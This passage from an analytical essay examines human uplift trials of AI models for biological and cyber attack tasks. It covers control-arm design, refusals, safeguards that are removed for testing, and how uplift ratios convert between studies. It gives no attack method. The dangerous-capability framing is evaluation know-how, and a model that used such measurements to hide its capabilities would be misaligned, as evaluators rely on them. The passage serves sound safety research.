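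Neither study gave its control arm AI, so something else must account for any real difference between their results. RAND used 2025 models and gave people up to eight hours, which would favour a larger gain, but half of its AI users ran into refusals, which would favour a smaller one. Meta also ran its conditions in a fixed order, a complication that RAND's design avoids.

The larger gap is between these trials and the way developers usually test for cyber risk. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says it is concerned with how much a model helps unsophisticated, expert and state-level attackers, but it tests the model alone. The model gets a machine with standard hacking tools and 30 attempts at each challenge, while a participant in Meta's study got one hour. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had solved a network challenge unassisted for the first time.

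The only human comparison in this evaluation is in the difficulty ratings. A rating of "easy" means that a person would need less than an hour and a half, an estimate that Anthropic bases on expert judgment and some human baseline data and calls very rough. The ratings estimate how long a skilled person would take, not what a novice could do with a search engine. Even if a model solved every challenge, we would not know how much it helps a person, and that might then depend on whether the person has to do anything at all.

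### A trial with both controls

A study can measure the effect of the control arm directly by running an internet-only group and an existing-AI group alongside the new model, with the same tasks and graders for all. Anthropic's protocol trial for Claude Mythos Preview came close to this, because one group used Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale. But Anthropic usually removes the safeguards for these trials, so that group probably had a version the public cannot get. The internet-only group had only six people, so the comparison is also very imprecise.

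OpenAI's earlier trial with GPT-4o also had three arms, but both AI arms used the same underlying model, so the trial isolates the effect of refusals and cannot measure progress from one model to the next.

Without a better trial, the formula from the phishing experiments gives a rough conversion. Moving from an internet-only control to an existing-AI control divides the ratio by the uplift the existing AI provides over the internet alone. For public models of mid-2025, that uplift was about 1.4 in Active Site's laboratory and about 3.6 on the Scale AI team's tasks. If a later model made people five times as successful as they are with the internet alone, its ratio over those older models would be about 3.5 in the first setting and 1.4 in the second. The conversion assumes that people use old and new models equally well.

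This range is much wider than any effect that control arms are likely to have had on the published disagreement. Nobody can calculate what share of that disagreement they explain, because doing so would need trials that differ in their controls and little else. The biology trials use one type of control and differ in the model, refusals, task, time, team size, scoring and participants. There are also too few trials to separate so many causes statistically. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which tracks seven AI companies, lists a trial for Anthropic and "None" for the other six. Meta and OpenAI are among the six despite their 2024 studies, so the indicator probably covers only each company's recent models.

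Only the pair of 2025 trials gives usable bounds. In those trials, contamination of the control arm accounts for between almost none and a third of the gap, and the higher figure holds only if every non-respondent in Active Site's survey cheated throughout.

Keeping AI answers out of the control groups might widen the disagreement between the planning studies. Anthropic does not say how it kept the AI answers in search results from its control group. If those answers gave each control participant a fifth of the benefit of Opus 4, the group would have scored about 15.5% without them rather than 25%, and the multiplier would have been about 4.1 rather than 2.5. RAND's teams worked in 2023, before most people saw such answers, so a similar correction would change its result much less.
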